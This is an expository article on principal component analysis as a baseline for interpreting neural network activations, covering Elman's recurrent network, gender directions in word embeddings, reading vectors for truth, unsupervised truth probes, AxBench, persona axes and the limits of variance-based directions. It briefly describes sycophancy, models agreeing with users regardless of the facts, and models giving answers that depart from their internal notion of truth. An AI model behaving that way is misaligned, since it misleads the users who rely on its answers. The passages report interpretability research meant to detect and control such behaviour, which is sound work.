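# Principal component analysis of neural activations as an interpretability baseline

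## What principal component analysis does, and its first uses on neural networks

Principal component analysis (PCA) describes a set of vectors using new axes, sorted by how much the vectors vary along each one. Karl Pearson (1901) and Harold Hotelling (1933) developed the method. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, present it as a way to shrink a large dataset while losing as little information as possible. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks inspect the leading axes in the hope that some of them stand for concepts. They also use PCA as a baseline that more elaborate methods ought to beat.

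### Activations, the residual stream and features

A neural network processes its input in layers. For each input or token (a word or piece of a word), each layer produces a vector of numbers called an activation. This vector is a point in a space with one dimension for each number. In language models, the space has hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

Most current language models are transformers, whose layers all read from one running activation vector, the residual stream, and add their outputs back to it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the residual stream at any layer as the vector for the input token plus the sum of everything that earlier layers have added. This arrangement doesn't favor individual coordinates, so a concept need not align with one of them and may lie along any direction in the space.

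A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and the working assumption is that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. If so, projecting an activation onto that direction measures how strongly the property is present. There are known exceptions, and Barez and colleagues treat the assumption as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Beyond a correlation, they also ask for evidence that changing the activation along a feature's direction changes the model's behaviour to match. PCA alone cannot provide this evidence because it uses only the recorded activations.

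### The procedure

1. Run the network, with its weights frozen, on N inputs and save the activation xᵢ that one chosen layer produces for each.
2. Compute the mean activation x̄ and subtract it from every xᵢ.
3. Form the covariance matrix C = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together.
4. Find the eigenvectors of C, the directions that C stretches or shrinks without turning, and sort them by eigenvalue, the factor of stretching.
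5. Project each centred activation onto the eigenvectors to get its scores.

The variance of the data along a unit vector w is wᵀCw. Maximising this while holding the length of w at one leads to the equation Cw = λw, so the solutions are eigenvectors of C, and the variance along each is its eigenvalue λ. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is therefore the first principal component, PC1. Each later component has the greatest variance among directions orthogonal to all the earlier ones. Dividing a component's eigenvalue by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives its share of the variance. The sign of a component is arbitrary because the variance along w and −w is the same.

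PCA can be worked out by hand for four two-dimensional activations, (8, 2), (2, 2), (5, 3) and (5, 1). Their mean is (5, 2), and subtracting it leaves (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The covariance matrix is diagonal, with entries 18/4 = 4.5 and 2/4 = 0.5, so the eigenvectors are the two coordinate axes. PC1 is horizontal and has 90% of the variance, and PC2 is vertical and has the other 10%. The variance along any other direction is between 0.5 and 4.5 (at 45 degrees it is 2.5). Without subtracting the mean, the leading direction would tilt about 19 degrees from the horizontal, because it would mostly reflect the points' average position rather than their spread.

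### Reconstruction, autoencoders and the singular value decomposition

Keeping only the first few scores compresses the data, and PCA does this as well as any linear method can. Plaut (2018) states in *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders* that, among all m-dimensional subspaces, the one spanned by the first m components gives the smallest total squared error when the centred data is rebuilt from its projections. In the example, PC1 alone rebuilds the first two points exactly and sends the other two, (5, 3) and (5, 1), to the mean. The squared error is 2 out of a total of 20, so the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0.1. Those last two points are now indistinguishable, which would be a serious loss if the vertical coordinate carried the property of interest.

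The reconstruction error does not depend on which axes are used within the chosen subspace. An autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input through a narrow middle layer, illustrates this. If the autoencoder is linear, its best solution spans the same subspace as PCA, but its weights need not equal the principal components. *PCAE* (2026) credits Baldi and Hornik's 1989 work with the exact form of this solution, in which the PCA encoder is multiplied by any invertible matrix and the PCA decoder by its inverse. The two matrices cancel, so the reconstruction stays the same.

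Plaut trained such a network to compress images of handwritten digits from 784 numbers to 16. The learned decoder vectors looked nothing like the principal components. He recovered the components, up to sign, by further decomposing the decoder's weights. He offered this step as a hypothesis after an earlier attempt at a proof failed. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) contains a proof for networks trained with a penalty on the squared size of the weights.

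Besides reconstructing the data well, PCA requires its axes to be orthogonal and their scores to be uncorrelated, and it orders the axes by decreasing variance. None of these requirements concerns meaning, so meeting them doesn't show whether the axes mean anything.

Plaut used the singular value decomposition (SVD), which factors any matrix into orthogonal input directions, orthogonal output directions, and non-negative strengths, called singular values, that link the directions in pairs. PCA is the SVD applied to the matrix of centred activations. If each column is one activation, the output directions are the principal components, and the squared singular values divided by N are the variances. For the four points above, the singular values are √18 and √2, so the variances are again 4.5 and 0.5.

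### Elman's recurrent network

*Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (Elman, 1991) is an early application of principal component analysis to a neural network. The cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman asked whether a network that only predicts the next word would come to represent grammar. His simple recurrent network had 70 hidden units. After each word, it copied their activations into context units, which fed back into the hidden units together with the next word. The hidden state thus served as the network's memory of the sentence so far.

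The sentences came from a small artificial grammar with a vocabulary of 23 items. Verbs had to agree in number with their subjects, and each verb required, allowed or ruled out a direct object. Nouns could take relative clauses, which could themselves contain relative clauses, as in "boys who girls who dogs chase see hear". Each word was represented by an arbitrary code with a single bit switched on, so the input didn't show whether a word was a noun or a verb, or singular or plural. Elman trained the network in four phases of 10,000 sentences each, starting with only simple sentences and ending with 75% complex ones. In pilot work, networks trained on the full mixture from the start had failed to learn it. On new sentences, the mean cosine between the trained network's predictions and the actual probabilities of the next words was 0.852.

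Elman used PCA because people can't visualize a 70-dimensional space, and because he had no reason to expect the distinctions that mattered to correspond to single hidden units. He ran the training set through the frozen network, saved the hidden states and computed the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix. Then he fed in a few matched sentences and plotted how the hidden state moved with each word along one or two chosen components.

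Singular and plural subjects differed along PC2. The paths for "boy hears boys" and "boys hear boys" separated at the first word and rejoined after the main verb, when the subject's number no longer mattered. When a clause came between subject and verb, as in "boy who boys chase chases boy" and its counterpart with a plural subject, the paths stayed apart until the main verb. Verb types differed in the plane of PC1 and PC3, where "walks", "sees" and "chases" had systematically different positions. PC4 separated nouns from verbs.

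To examine how the network represented depth of embedding, Elman plotted its activations along PC1 and PC11. A main clause traced a characteristic shape in this plane, and a relative clause traced the same shape, shifted along PC1 and slightly along PC11. Each deeper clause shifted the shape further, until the pattern degraded after about three levels.

One of the components that Elman found informative ranked eleventh of 70 in variance, so keeping only the first ten would have discarded it. Components and grammatical properties also did not match one to one. It took two components to show verb type, and PC1 helped show both verb type and depth.

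The study has limits that apply to much later work of this kind. Elman chose the axes by looking at the plots, and some of the 2,415 possible pairs of the 70 components might look orderly by chance. He answered that the embedding pattern recurred in all sentences of the same grammatical form. He did not test whether moving the hidden state along a component changed the network's predictions. He pointed out that PCA is linear, while the next layer of the network may combine the components non-linearly, so PCA could give an incomplete picture.

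### Differences between word pairs

Elman's matched sentences shared most of their content and differed in one property. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) used the same idea to prepare the data for PCA. They wanted to find the direction that represented gender in a word embedding, a table that assigns each word one fixed vector, here of 300 numbers learned from Google News articles. A single pair such as "woman" and "man" gives a noisy estimate, partly because "man" has other uses (as an exclamation, or for people in general). So they took ten pairs, including she/he, daughter/son and Mary/John, subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and computed the principal components of the ten differences.

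One component accounted for most of the variance. As a check, Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated the analysis on ten random unit vectors, averaging over 1,000 draws, and the components' shares of the variance declined only gradually. The difference supports the interpretation that the pairs share a direction, which the researchers took to be gender. They then used this direction to measure stereotypes in the vectors for occupations and to remove the gender component from words that ought to be neutral.

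Subtracting the mean of the ten differences before PCA can remove the direction they share. If all ten were the same vector g, only zero vectors would remain, and PCA would find nothing. The debiasing algorithm in the paper instead subtracts from each word the mean of its own pair. The two words then sit at plus and minus half their difference, the covariance matrix becomes proportional to the sum of dᵢdᵢᵀ over the differences dᵢ, and a shared direction becomes the first principal component. Later researchers applied the approach to the activations of language models, replacing word pairs with contrast pairs, which are two inputs alike except for the concept under study. They called the resulting direction a reading vector.

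### Superposition, sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis

PCA can return no more components than the space has dimensions, but a network may represent more features than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained small networks on artificial data and found that the networks represented more features than they had dimensions when each feature was present only rarely. This is called superposition. The features lie along directions that are not orthogonal, so they interfere somewhat when several are active together. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress, but it is influential and gives a reason to expect that orthogonal components will miss features.

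A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a response to superposition. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a common design. An encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers and sets all but the K largest to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the K corresponding directions. Other versions replace the fixed K with a penalty on the size of the numbers. An SAE can have far more directions than the activation has dimensions, but each activation uses only a few. The choice of axes makes no difference to a linear autoencoder, whereas an SAE has to find directions that allow a short description of each activation.

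Independent component analysis (ICA) is also linear and finds at most as many directions as there are dimensions, but it uses more than the covariance. It first whitens the centred data by dividing each principal score by the square root of its eigenvalue, so that every direction has a variance of one and the directions can no longer be ranked by variance. As Liu and Han (2026) explain in *ICA Lens*, the algorithm then rotates the axes until the scores along them are as non-Gaussian as possible. The motivation is that a direction that responds strongly to a few tokens and hardly at all to the rest will have a markedly non-Gaussian distribution.

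These methods differ greatly in the computation and storage they need. Liu and Han report that Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, contains hundreds of SAEs, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, and required about 20 pebibytes of stored activations and more than a fifth of GPT-3's training compute. PCA on one layer requires a pass over the activations and the eigenvectors of one matrix, with no training and almost nothing to tune. This makes PCA a useful baseline. A method that needs much more computation should find something PCA does not, so an interpretable direction from an SAE is evidence for the SAE only if PCA does not find one as good in the same activations.

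## Reading concepts and truth from the first principal component

The word-pair method of Bolukbasi and colleagues also works on the activations of language models. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) developed it into a general procedure called linear artificial tomography (LAT). The researcher picks a concept in advance, such as truthfulness, happiness or risk, and applies PCA to differences between activations to look for the concept's direction.

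### Linear artificial tomography

1. Collect short texts in which the concept varies, and put each into a template that asks about the concept. For truthfulness, the template presents a question and an answer and ends with "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is".
2. Run the model on each prompt and save the activation at the last token.
3. Group the texts into pairs, subtract one activation from the other in each pair, and normalise the differences. Between 5 and 128 pairs are usually enough.
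4. Apply PCA to the differences. PC1 is the reading vector.
5. Use labelled examples to choose the sign of the reading vector, so that a higher score means more of the concept.
6. To score a new text, put it into the same template and take the dot product of its activation with the reading vector.

The last token is a natural choice because the model is about to state the amount there. The main alternative is the token that names the concept. Zou and colleagues compared the two positions in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2-Chat, Meta's 2023 chat model, by testing how well each predicted the happiness of a scenario. Accuracy at the last token fell from 79.2% to 67.8% when the prompt included a misleading opinion from the user. At the token "happiness", it fell only from 76.5% to 74.6%.

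When the target is a behaviour, such as lying, rather than a property of a text, LAT runs the model on the same text under two opposite instructions, for example to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person. It takes activations from every token of the response, subtracts one set from the other, and reverses the sign of every second difference.

### Why the differences need mixed signs

As with the word pairs, subtracting the mean can remove the direction that the differences share. Suppose each difference is a shared concept vector (2, 0) plus a residual from everything else that distinguishes the two texts. The residual has a mean of zero, and its horizontal and vertical components are uncorrelated, with variances of 1 and 3. If every difference is "with the concept" minus "without", the mean difference is (2, 0). PCA subtracts this mean and leaves only the residuals, so PC1 is vertical,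 perpendicular to the concept vector.

If we reverse the sign of every second difference, half of them centre on (2, 0) and half on (−2, 0), so the mean is zero and subtracting it changes nothing. The average squared horizontal coordinate is 2² + 1 = 5 and the vertical one is still 3, so PC1 is horizontal and gives the concept direction.

Even with mixed signs, PC1 can miss the concept. If the residual variances are 1 and 9, the two second moments are 5 and 9, and PC1 is again the nuisance direction. In this example, PC1 finds the concept only if the squared length of the shared vector, plus the residual variance along it, exceeds the residual variance in the other direction. More pairs don't help, because they only make the estimates of 5 and 9 more precise.

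The difference in means, which is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it, still points to (2, 0) in both cases. Its vertical error has a standard deviation of √(9/100) = 0.3 with 100 pairs and shrinks as the number of pairs grows. Unlike PCA on differences with mixed signs, this method requires someone to label which text in each pair has the concept.

Random pairing makes it harder to find the concept with PCA. If half of the texts have the concept, about half of the random pairs will match on it, and their differences will contain only the residual. With residual variances of 1 horizontally and 3 vertically, the horizontal second moment drops from 5 to ½ × 4 + 1 = 3, equal to the vertical one. Zou and colleagues still pair at random by default when reading concepts. They found that this often works, though pairs that differ more in the concept give more consistent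 results.

### The TruthfulQA result

TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In its MC1 version, the model must pick the correct answer from several choices. Zou and colleagues compared three ways of choosing, and averaged the accuracy of each over the three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat. Choosing the answer that the model considered most probable gave an accuracy of 32.3%. Using a heuristic prompt, under which the model rated each answer's truthfulness on a verbal scale from "Very low" to "Very high", raised this to 47.2%. LAT reached between 56.8% and 60.7%, depending on which of three small sets of examples was used to compute the reading vector.

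This was a strong result in 2023, and none of the examples came from TruthfulQA's test questions. Zou and colleagues called the method unsupervised because PCA itself used no labels, but they used labelled examples to choose the sign and the layer. The choice of layer can matter a great deal. For the 13-billion-parameter model with one set of examples, the layer chosen on the validation examples gave 54.2%, while the best layer gave 64.2%.

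"Representation Engineering" concludes that the models have a consistent internal concept of truth and often give answers that depart from it. But the heuristic prompt closes much of the gap without reading any activations, so part of the low standard score comes from how the question is asked. The paper also acknowledges that LAT alone shows only a correlation.

The reading vector can also fail to capture the intended concept. On other question-answering benchmarks, a small fraction of runs scored well below the average. Zou and colleagues attribute these failures to samples whose examples happened to share superficial features, which PC1 then captured. Such coincidences are expected because the samples contained far fewer examples than there were dimensions.

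### Truth directions without labels

A year earlier, Burns, Ye and colleagues had used PCA as a baseline for a more elaborate method in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They wanted to answer yes-no questions from a model's activations without labels, since people may be unable to label hard questions correctly. They completed each question once with "Yes" and once with "No". This gave a contrast pair, two texts that differ in their last word, one true and the other false.

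To remove the effect of the last word, they subtracted the mean "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and did the same for "No". The subtraction is useful here because the difference that all pairs share is the unwanted one. The difference in truth remains because "Yes" is correct for some questions and "No" for others, so its sign already varies from pair to pair.

The main method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a linear probe, which scores each text along a direction in activation space and converts the score into a probability that the text is true. The training loss is low if the probabilities for the two texts in a pair add up to one and are not both close to a half. The baseline applies PCA to the differences between the paired texts' activations and answers according to the sign of each pair's PC1 score.

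Averaged over five models and ten datasets, PC1 was 70.1% accurate and CCS 71.2%. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues left a sixth model, T0, out of these averages because its training had included most of the datasets. On T0, PC1 was 65.3% accurate and CCS 77.6%.

Burns and colleagues took the success of PC1 as evidence that truth is a salient feature that often lies along a direction of high variance in the differences. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, argued that these methods find whatever is most salient, whether or not it is knowledge. They first proved that the CCS loss can't distinguish truth from other properties. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, a probe can output 1 for the "Yes" text and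 0 for the "No" text when the property is present, and the reverse when it is absent. The two outputs always add up to one and are never uncertain, so the loss is zero.

They then tested this on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. Each contrast pair labelled a review once as positive and once as negative. They added "Banana" after the label in a random half of the pairs and "Shed" in the other half. PC1 predicted the added word well, but its accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to chance. Both texts in a pair contained the same word, so any fixed contribution from it would cancel in the difference, and the word must therefore have changed how the model encoded the label.

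A more realistic version inserted a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice before the label. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that the direction may instead register only whether Alice's opinion and the label match, which also would not be the model's knowledge of the review.

PCA held up better in a third test, where the prompt only implied Alice's opinion by saying that she always gives wrong answers about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting points, tracked Alice's opinion, while PCA still classified the company texts accurately. A distracting feature therefore misleads PCA only if it is prominent enough to displace the right one. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the subtraction step removes the most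 salient difference within pairs but doesn't guarantee that the next most salient is knowledge.

Across the experiments, CCS and PCA agreed more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. This suggests that most of CCS's accuracy comes from the contrast pairs and that the consistency requirement adds little.

### Later work on truth directions

More recent studies examine when a truth direction exists and how far it generalises. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) presents preliminary evidence that consistent truth directions appear only in more capable models, where simple linear probes can find them. It leaves open whether the models use these directions to produce their answers.

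*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that truth directions vary strongly between layers. They emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks and in later layers for reasoning tasks. Even a simple instruction to judge correctness changed their geometry and how well probes generalised. A reading vector from one layer, task and prompt may therefore fail when any of these changes.

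*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) uses a method close to PCA. It takes the dominant direction from a singular value decomposition of the differences in activations between true and false statements in minimal pairs, and tests it on 14 models from six families. If the differences are not centred first, mixed signs do not affect the decomposition, because reversing a difference d leaves its contribution ddᵀ unchanged. Labels are then needed only to decide which end of the axis means "true".

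Taking differences matters, as a small study of raw activations illustrates. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 4B model 85 statements, some coherent and others contradictory, paradoxical or otherwise puzzling. At layer 12, PC1 held 92.2% of the variance, but its scores correlated at 0.99995 with the length of the activation vector, so it measured overall scale and showed almost nothing about coherence. A probe trained with labels could still separate coherent statements from the rest, with a balanced accuracy of 0.69 at that layer and 0.79 at layer 18 (chance is 0.5).

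### AxBench

Truth is only one concept, and researchers can tune templates and examples to suit it. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts, taken from existing descriptions of SAE features, in two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 texts containing it, and the Gemma model under test wrote 72 ordinary responses without it.

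In the detection task, each method scored new texts for the presence of the concept. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so 0.5 is chance. In the steering task, Wu and colleagues added a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model wrote a response. A language model gave the response three ratings from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is low if any of them is low.

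| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The difference in means beat LAT and PCA by a wide margin in both concept detection and steering. LAT was slightly better than the SAEs at detection but worse at steering. The linear probe detected concepts almost perfectly but steered worse than PCA, so a direction that detects a concept well may still be poor for steering.

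The setup was unfavourable to both PCA methods. For PCA, Wu and colleagues used only texts that contained the concept. Centring these activations removes what they share, including the concept's average contribution, so PC1 follows the largest remaining variation. For LAT, they paired activations at random from all the training texts, without matching the texts or using a template to ask about the concept. Many pairs would have matched on the concept but differed in topic and wording, the hard case in the calculation above.

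Choosing better texts might not have helped, since Wu and colleagues found no significant difference for either PCA or LAT between using only the positive texts and using all of them. The results show that PC1 is a weak concept detector when the data is not arranged around the concept, but they don't show how LAT would perform with matched pairs and its original templates.

The SAE scores also depended on how features were selected. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled training texts to pick the best SAE feature for each concept, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) defended SAEs in *Steering LLMs?*, using a supervised procedure to select and label features. This brought SAE steering close to AxBench's score for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but it remained below prompting. They did not make a similar change to PCA or LAT.

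### Personas and sycophancy

PCA has had a clearer success with the characters that language models can play. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 roles, including an editor, a jester and a ghost. Each model answered the same 240 questions under five system prompts per role. The researchers discarded responses that didn't express the role and averaged the activations over the rest, separately for full and partial role-play, which gave between 377 and 463 role vectors per model. They then subtracted the mean role vector and applied PCA.

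In all three models, PC1 ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as a bard or a ghost, to roles like reviewer and consultant. The roles' positions along PC1 correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. Lu and colleagues also projected the models' default behaviour, without any role, onto the components. On a scale where the most extreme roles sit at 0 and 1, the default Assistant was 0.03 from one end of PC1 and at least 0.27 from either end of each of the next nine components.

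The later components were harder to interpret. PC2 was similar in Qwen and Llama but different in Gemma, and Gemma's PC3 was nearly orthogonal to PC3 in the other two.

PC1 probably did so well here because of how the data were prepared. Every role answered the same questions, and averaging over hundreds of responses cancelled much of the variation in content and wording, so the vectors given to PCA differed mainly in persona. On ordinary chat responses, the persona components accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations, so the first component of a PCA on those responses might well have captured something else.

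Lu and colleagues then computed a direction without PCA, which they call the Assistant Axis, by subtracting the mean of the role vectors from the default Assistant's mean activation. Its cosine similarity with PC1 was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model and above 0.60 at all layers. A cosine of 0.71 is an angle of about 45 degrees, which is very close for two directions in a space of thousands of dimensions but far from identical.

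Steering away from the Assistant end made the models more willing to take on other identities, and larger pushes often produced a mystical or theatrical style. These effects are causal evidence for the interpretation. Steering with PC1 worked about as well as steering with the difference in means. Lu and colleagues recommend the difference in means for other models, because PC1 is not guaranteed to be the Assistant Axis in them.

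*PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports a more mixed result for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts. Multiplying each of the ten leading components by the model's output matrix showed which tokens each direction made more likely. One side consistently favoured analytical words such as "reasoning" and "fact". The other favoured words of agreement, such as "indeed" and "truly", along with fragments of computer code with no clear connection to sycophancy. The control method needed a residual component alongside the PCA subspace to compensate for this noise.

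## Why the directions of greatest variance can miss features

PCA found concepts most reliably when researchers had arranged the data so that one property varied and little else did. In ordinary activations, many features vary at once, and the principal components usually differ from the feature directions. One reason is that the covariance matrix doesn't contain enough information to determine the feature directions. The other is that the variance along a direction is a poor guide to what the network uses that direction for.

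### Different features, same covariance

Suppose each activation x is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by a coefficient for how strongly the feature is present. Then x = Fa, where the columns of F are the feature directions and a lists the coefficients. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this additive model to define superposition. If the coefficients are independent and the diagonal matrix D holds their variances, the covariance matrix of the activations is C = F D Fᵀ.

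PCA uses only the covariance matrix C, and many different F give the same C. If B is F with each column multiplied by the standard deviation of its coefficient, then C = BBᵀ. For any rotation Q, (BQ)(BQ)ᵀ = BQQᵀBᵀ = BBᵀ, so the columns of BQ are another set of directions that give the same covariance matrix. PCA always returns an orthogonal set, whichever set produced the data, and collecting more data doesn't change this.

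PCA also produces no more components than the activation space has dimensions. This is a severe limit under superposition, because the number of nearly orthogonal directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI Safety*).

If two unit feature directions f₁ and f₂ have cosine c, and their coefficients both have variance v, the principal components are the sum and difference of the features rather than the features themselves. Multiplying the covariance C = v(f₁f₁ᵀ + f₂f₂ᵀ) by f₁ + f₂ gives v(1 + c)(f₁ + f₂), and multiplying it by f₁ − f₂ gives v(1 − c)(f₁ − f₂), so the eigenvalues are v(1 + c) and v(1 − c). With c = 0.2 and v = 1, the eigenvalues are 1.2 and 0.8, and PC1 lies 39 degrees from each feature. Making the features more nearly orthogonal doesn't help, because the angle approaches 45 degrees as c approaches zero. At exactly zero the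 eigenvalues are equal, so any pair of orthogonal axes in the plane of the features fits equally well.

Suppose three features have unit directions f₁, f₂ and f₃ at 120 degrees to one another in a plane. Each feature is active with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and has the value 1 when active and 0 otherwise, so the variance of each coefficient is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The sum of fᵢfᵢᵀ over the three directions is 1.5 times the identity matrix, so both eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are 0.09 × 1.5 = 0.135. Every direction in the plane therefore has the same variance, and the axes that PCA returns are arbitrary.

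**One common feature and two rare ones.** If the first feature's probability rises to 0.5, its variance rises from 0.09 to 0.25. This adds 0.16 to the variance along f₁, so the eigenvalues become 0.295 and 0.135. PC1 now points along f₁, the direction of the common feature. PC2 is perpendicular to it, so it is the difference of the two rare features' directions, f₂ − f₃, scaled to unit length. An input with only the second feature scores 0.87 higher on PC2 than an input with neither rare feature, and an input with only the third scores 0.87 lower. If both are present, their effects on the score cancel. A researcher who inspected the two ends of PC2 could easily describe it as a scale from one concept to its opposite, although the two features are unrelated.

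### What sparsity adds

The activations in the equal-probability example have structure that the covariance matrix doesn't capture. No feature is active on 72.9% of inputs, and exactly one is active on 24.3%. Two active features add up to a vector opposite the third, and all three add up to zero. As a result, 90% of the non-zero activations lie on one of the three feature directions, and a scatter plot would clearly show those directions.

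A round Gaussian cloud with a variance of 0.135 in every direction has the same covariance matrix but no preferred directions. The mean and covariance fully determine a Gaussian distribution, so no method could recover F from Gaussian data. To tell the two datasets apart, a method must use more than the covariance. Sparse methods look for directions that describe most activations with few non-zero coefficients. With the three feature directions, 90% of the non-zero activations need only one coefficient, whereas with f₁ and its perpendicular as axes, inputs with the second or third feature need two.

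Bruno Olshausen and David Field encountered this problem in the study of vision. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex respond to bars and edges of a particular orientation in a small part of the visual field. Several researchers had tried to explain these responses with learning rules that perform PCA. Olshausen and Field (1996) showed that the principal components of 8-by-8-pixel patches from natural scenes did not give a full set of patterns resembling those of simple cells. They argued in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* that pairwise statistics alone cannot describe many important forms of image structure.

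*Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996) looked for a code in which few elements are active for any one image, instead of for the directions of greatest variance. The learned patterns were localised and oriented, like those of simple cells. A follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), examined codes with more elements than the input has dimensions, so their patterns can't all be orthogonal. Sparse autoencoders apply the same idea to neural activations.

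Sparsity doesn't guarantee the right answer either. According to Levine, classical results on dictionary learning (inferring F and a together) show that the feature directions are determined up to order and scale if the coefficients are exactly sparse and their combinations are varied enough. Features in real networks tend to occur together, which violates these conditions. A sparse method might merge two such features into one direction, and Levine lists when this happens as an open problem.

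Whether PCA recovers a feature also depends on how its scores are read. Shi and colleagues describe two sparse features stored in a single dimension, which is possible if the first pushes the activation up and the second pushes it down. PCA finds this dimension, but its score mixes the two features, and no linear function of the score can explain more than half of either feature's variance. Using only positive scores for the first feature and only negative scores for the second brings the unexplained share toward zero as the features become rarer.

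### When the components are the features

If the columns of F are orthogonal unit vectors and the variances in D all differ, F D Fᵀ is the eigendecomposition of C, and PCA recovers every feature exactly. When the variances differ, small departures from orthogonality cause only small errors. In the first example, with a cosine of 0.2, raising the variance of the first feature to four times that of the second brings PC1 within 4 degrees of the first feature. PC2 is 15 degrees from the second feature because it must be perpendicular to PC1.

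PCA therefore suits data with a few nearly orthogonal features of clearly unequal variance. It also works better when the features are dense, meaning they vary on a large share of the inputs. A feature that is either absent or present at strength 1 has variance p(1 − p), where p is the probability that it is present. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at p = 0.001. Hundreds of rare features can together have more variance than a common one without any of them having its own component.

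PCA can still measure properties of the whole subspace when its individual axes aren't interpretable. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) uses the cumulative variance of the components to track how many dimensions of the residual stream a model uses during training. Trained embeddings had a lower effective rank than randomly initialised ones, meaning that fewer dimensions held most of their variance. This count doesn't depend on which axes span the subspace.

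### Variance is not importance

Even where PCA could recover the features, ranking them by variance can put the wrong ones first. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested this with networks whose features they had chosen. They trained a small network on 32 binary inputs to produce two separate yes-or-no outputs. The easy output copied one input, and the hard output indicated whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned both perfectly, and each feature had the same role, determining one output.

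*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature nevertheless accounted for more than 50% of the variance at the last hidden layer, and the hard one for about 5%. A plot of the first two components showed two clean clusters separated by the easy feature, with almost no trace of the hard one. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network still gave the easy output perfectly, but the hard output was at chance and stayed there until they kept at least four.

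The low-variance direction was also causal. Adding a multiple of the difference between a feature's "present" and "absent" activations flipped the network's answer for that feature without changing its answer for the other, unless the added vector was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller vector than the easy one because its "present" and "absent" activations were closer together.

Lampinen and colleagues trace the gap in variance between easy and hard features to two causes. First, networks learn easy features earlier, and features learned earlier end up with more variance. Training on the hard feature beforehand narrowed the gap but did not close it. Second, a network can compute a non-linear feature in several ways that leave different patterns in the activations, so the feature's variance spreads over more dimensions. The gap disappeared when the researchers both trained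 the network on the hard feature first and counted the variance from every pattern of that feature's inputs.

Rare features also had less variance than common ones of equal difficulty. Some of this difference is expected, because a binary feature present in a fraction p of examples has variance p(1 − p). That is 0.09 for the rare features, which were present in 10% of examples, and 0.25 for the common ones, which were present in 50%. The researchers attribute the effect to training, in which common features receive more updates and so are learned earlier.

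The bias towards easy features also appeared in transformers and image networks, but with exceptions. Residual image networks favoured shape over colour in one task, although colour was easier to learn. Some optimisers eventually produced a slight bias towards the hard feature when used with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Lampinen and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders may also favour easy features, because their training loss, a squared reconstruction error, gives more weight to features with high variance.

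### Anisotropy and rogue dimensions

Language models also have directions of very high variance that don't correspond to any concept of interest. An early sign was anisotropy, which researchers measure as the average cosine similarity between the activations of randomly chosen tokens. This average would be near zero if activations pointed evenly in all directions, but it is close to one in some layers of transformers.

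Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split cosine similarity into the contributions of individual coordinates in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, four language models with 768 dimensions each. In the later layers, between one and five "rogue dimensions" dominated the similarity. In two layers of XLNet, the most extreme case, a single coordinate contributed more than 99% of the average similarity. In XLNet's final layer, this coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others had a mean near zero and a standard deviation of 0.77.

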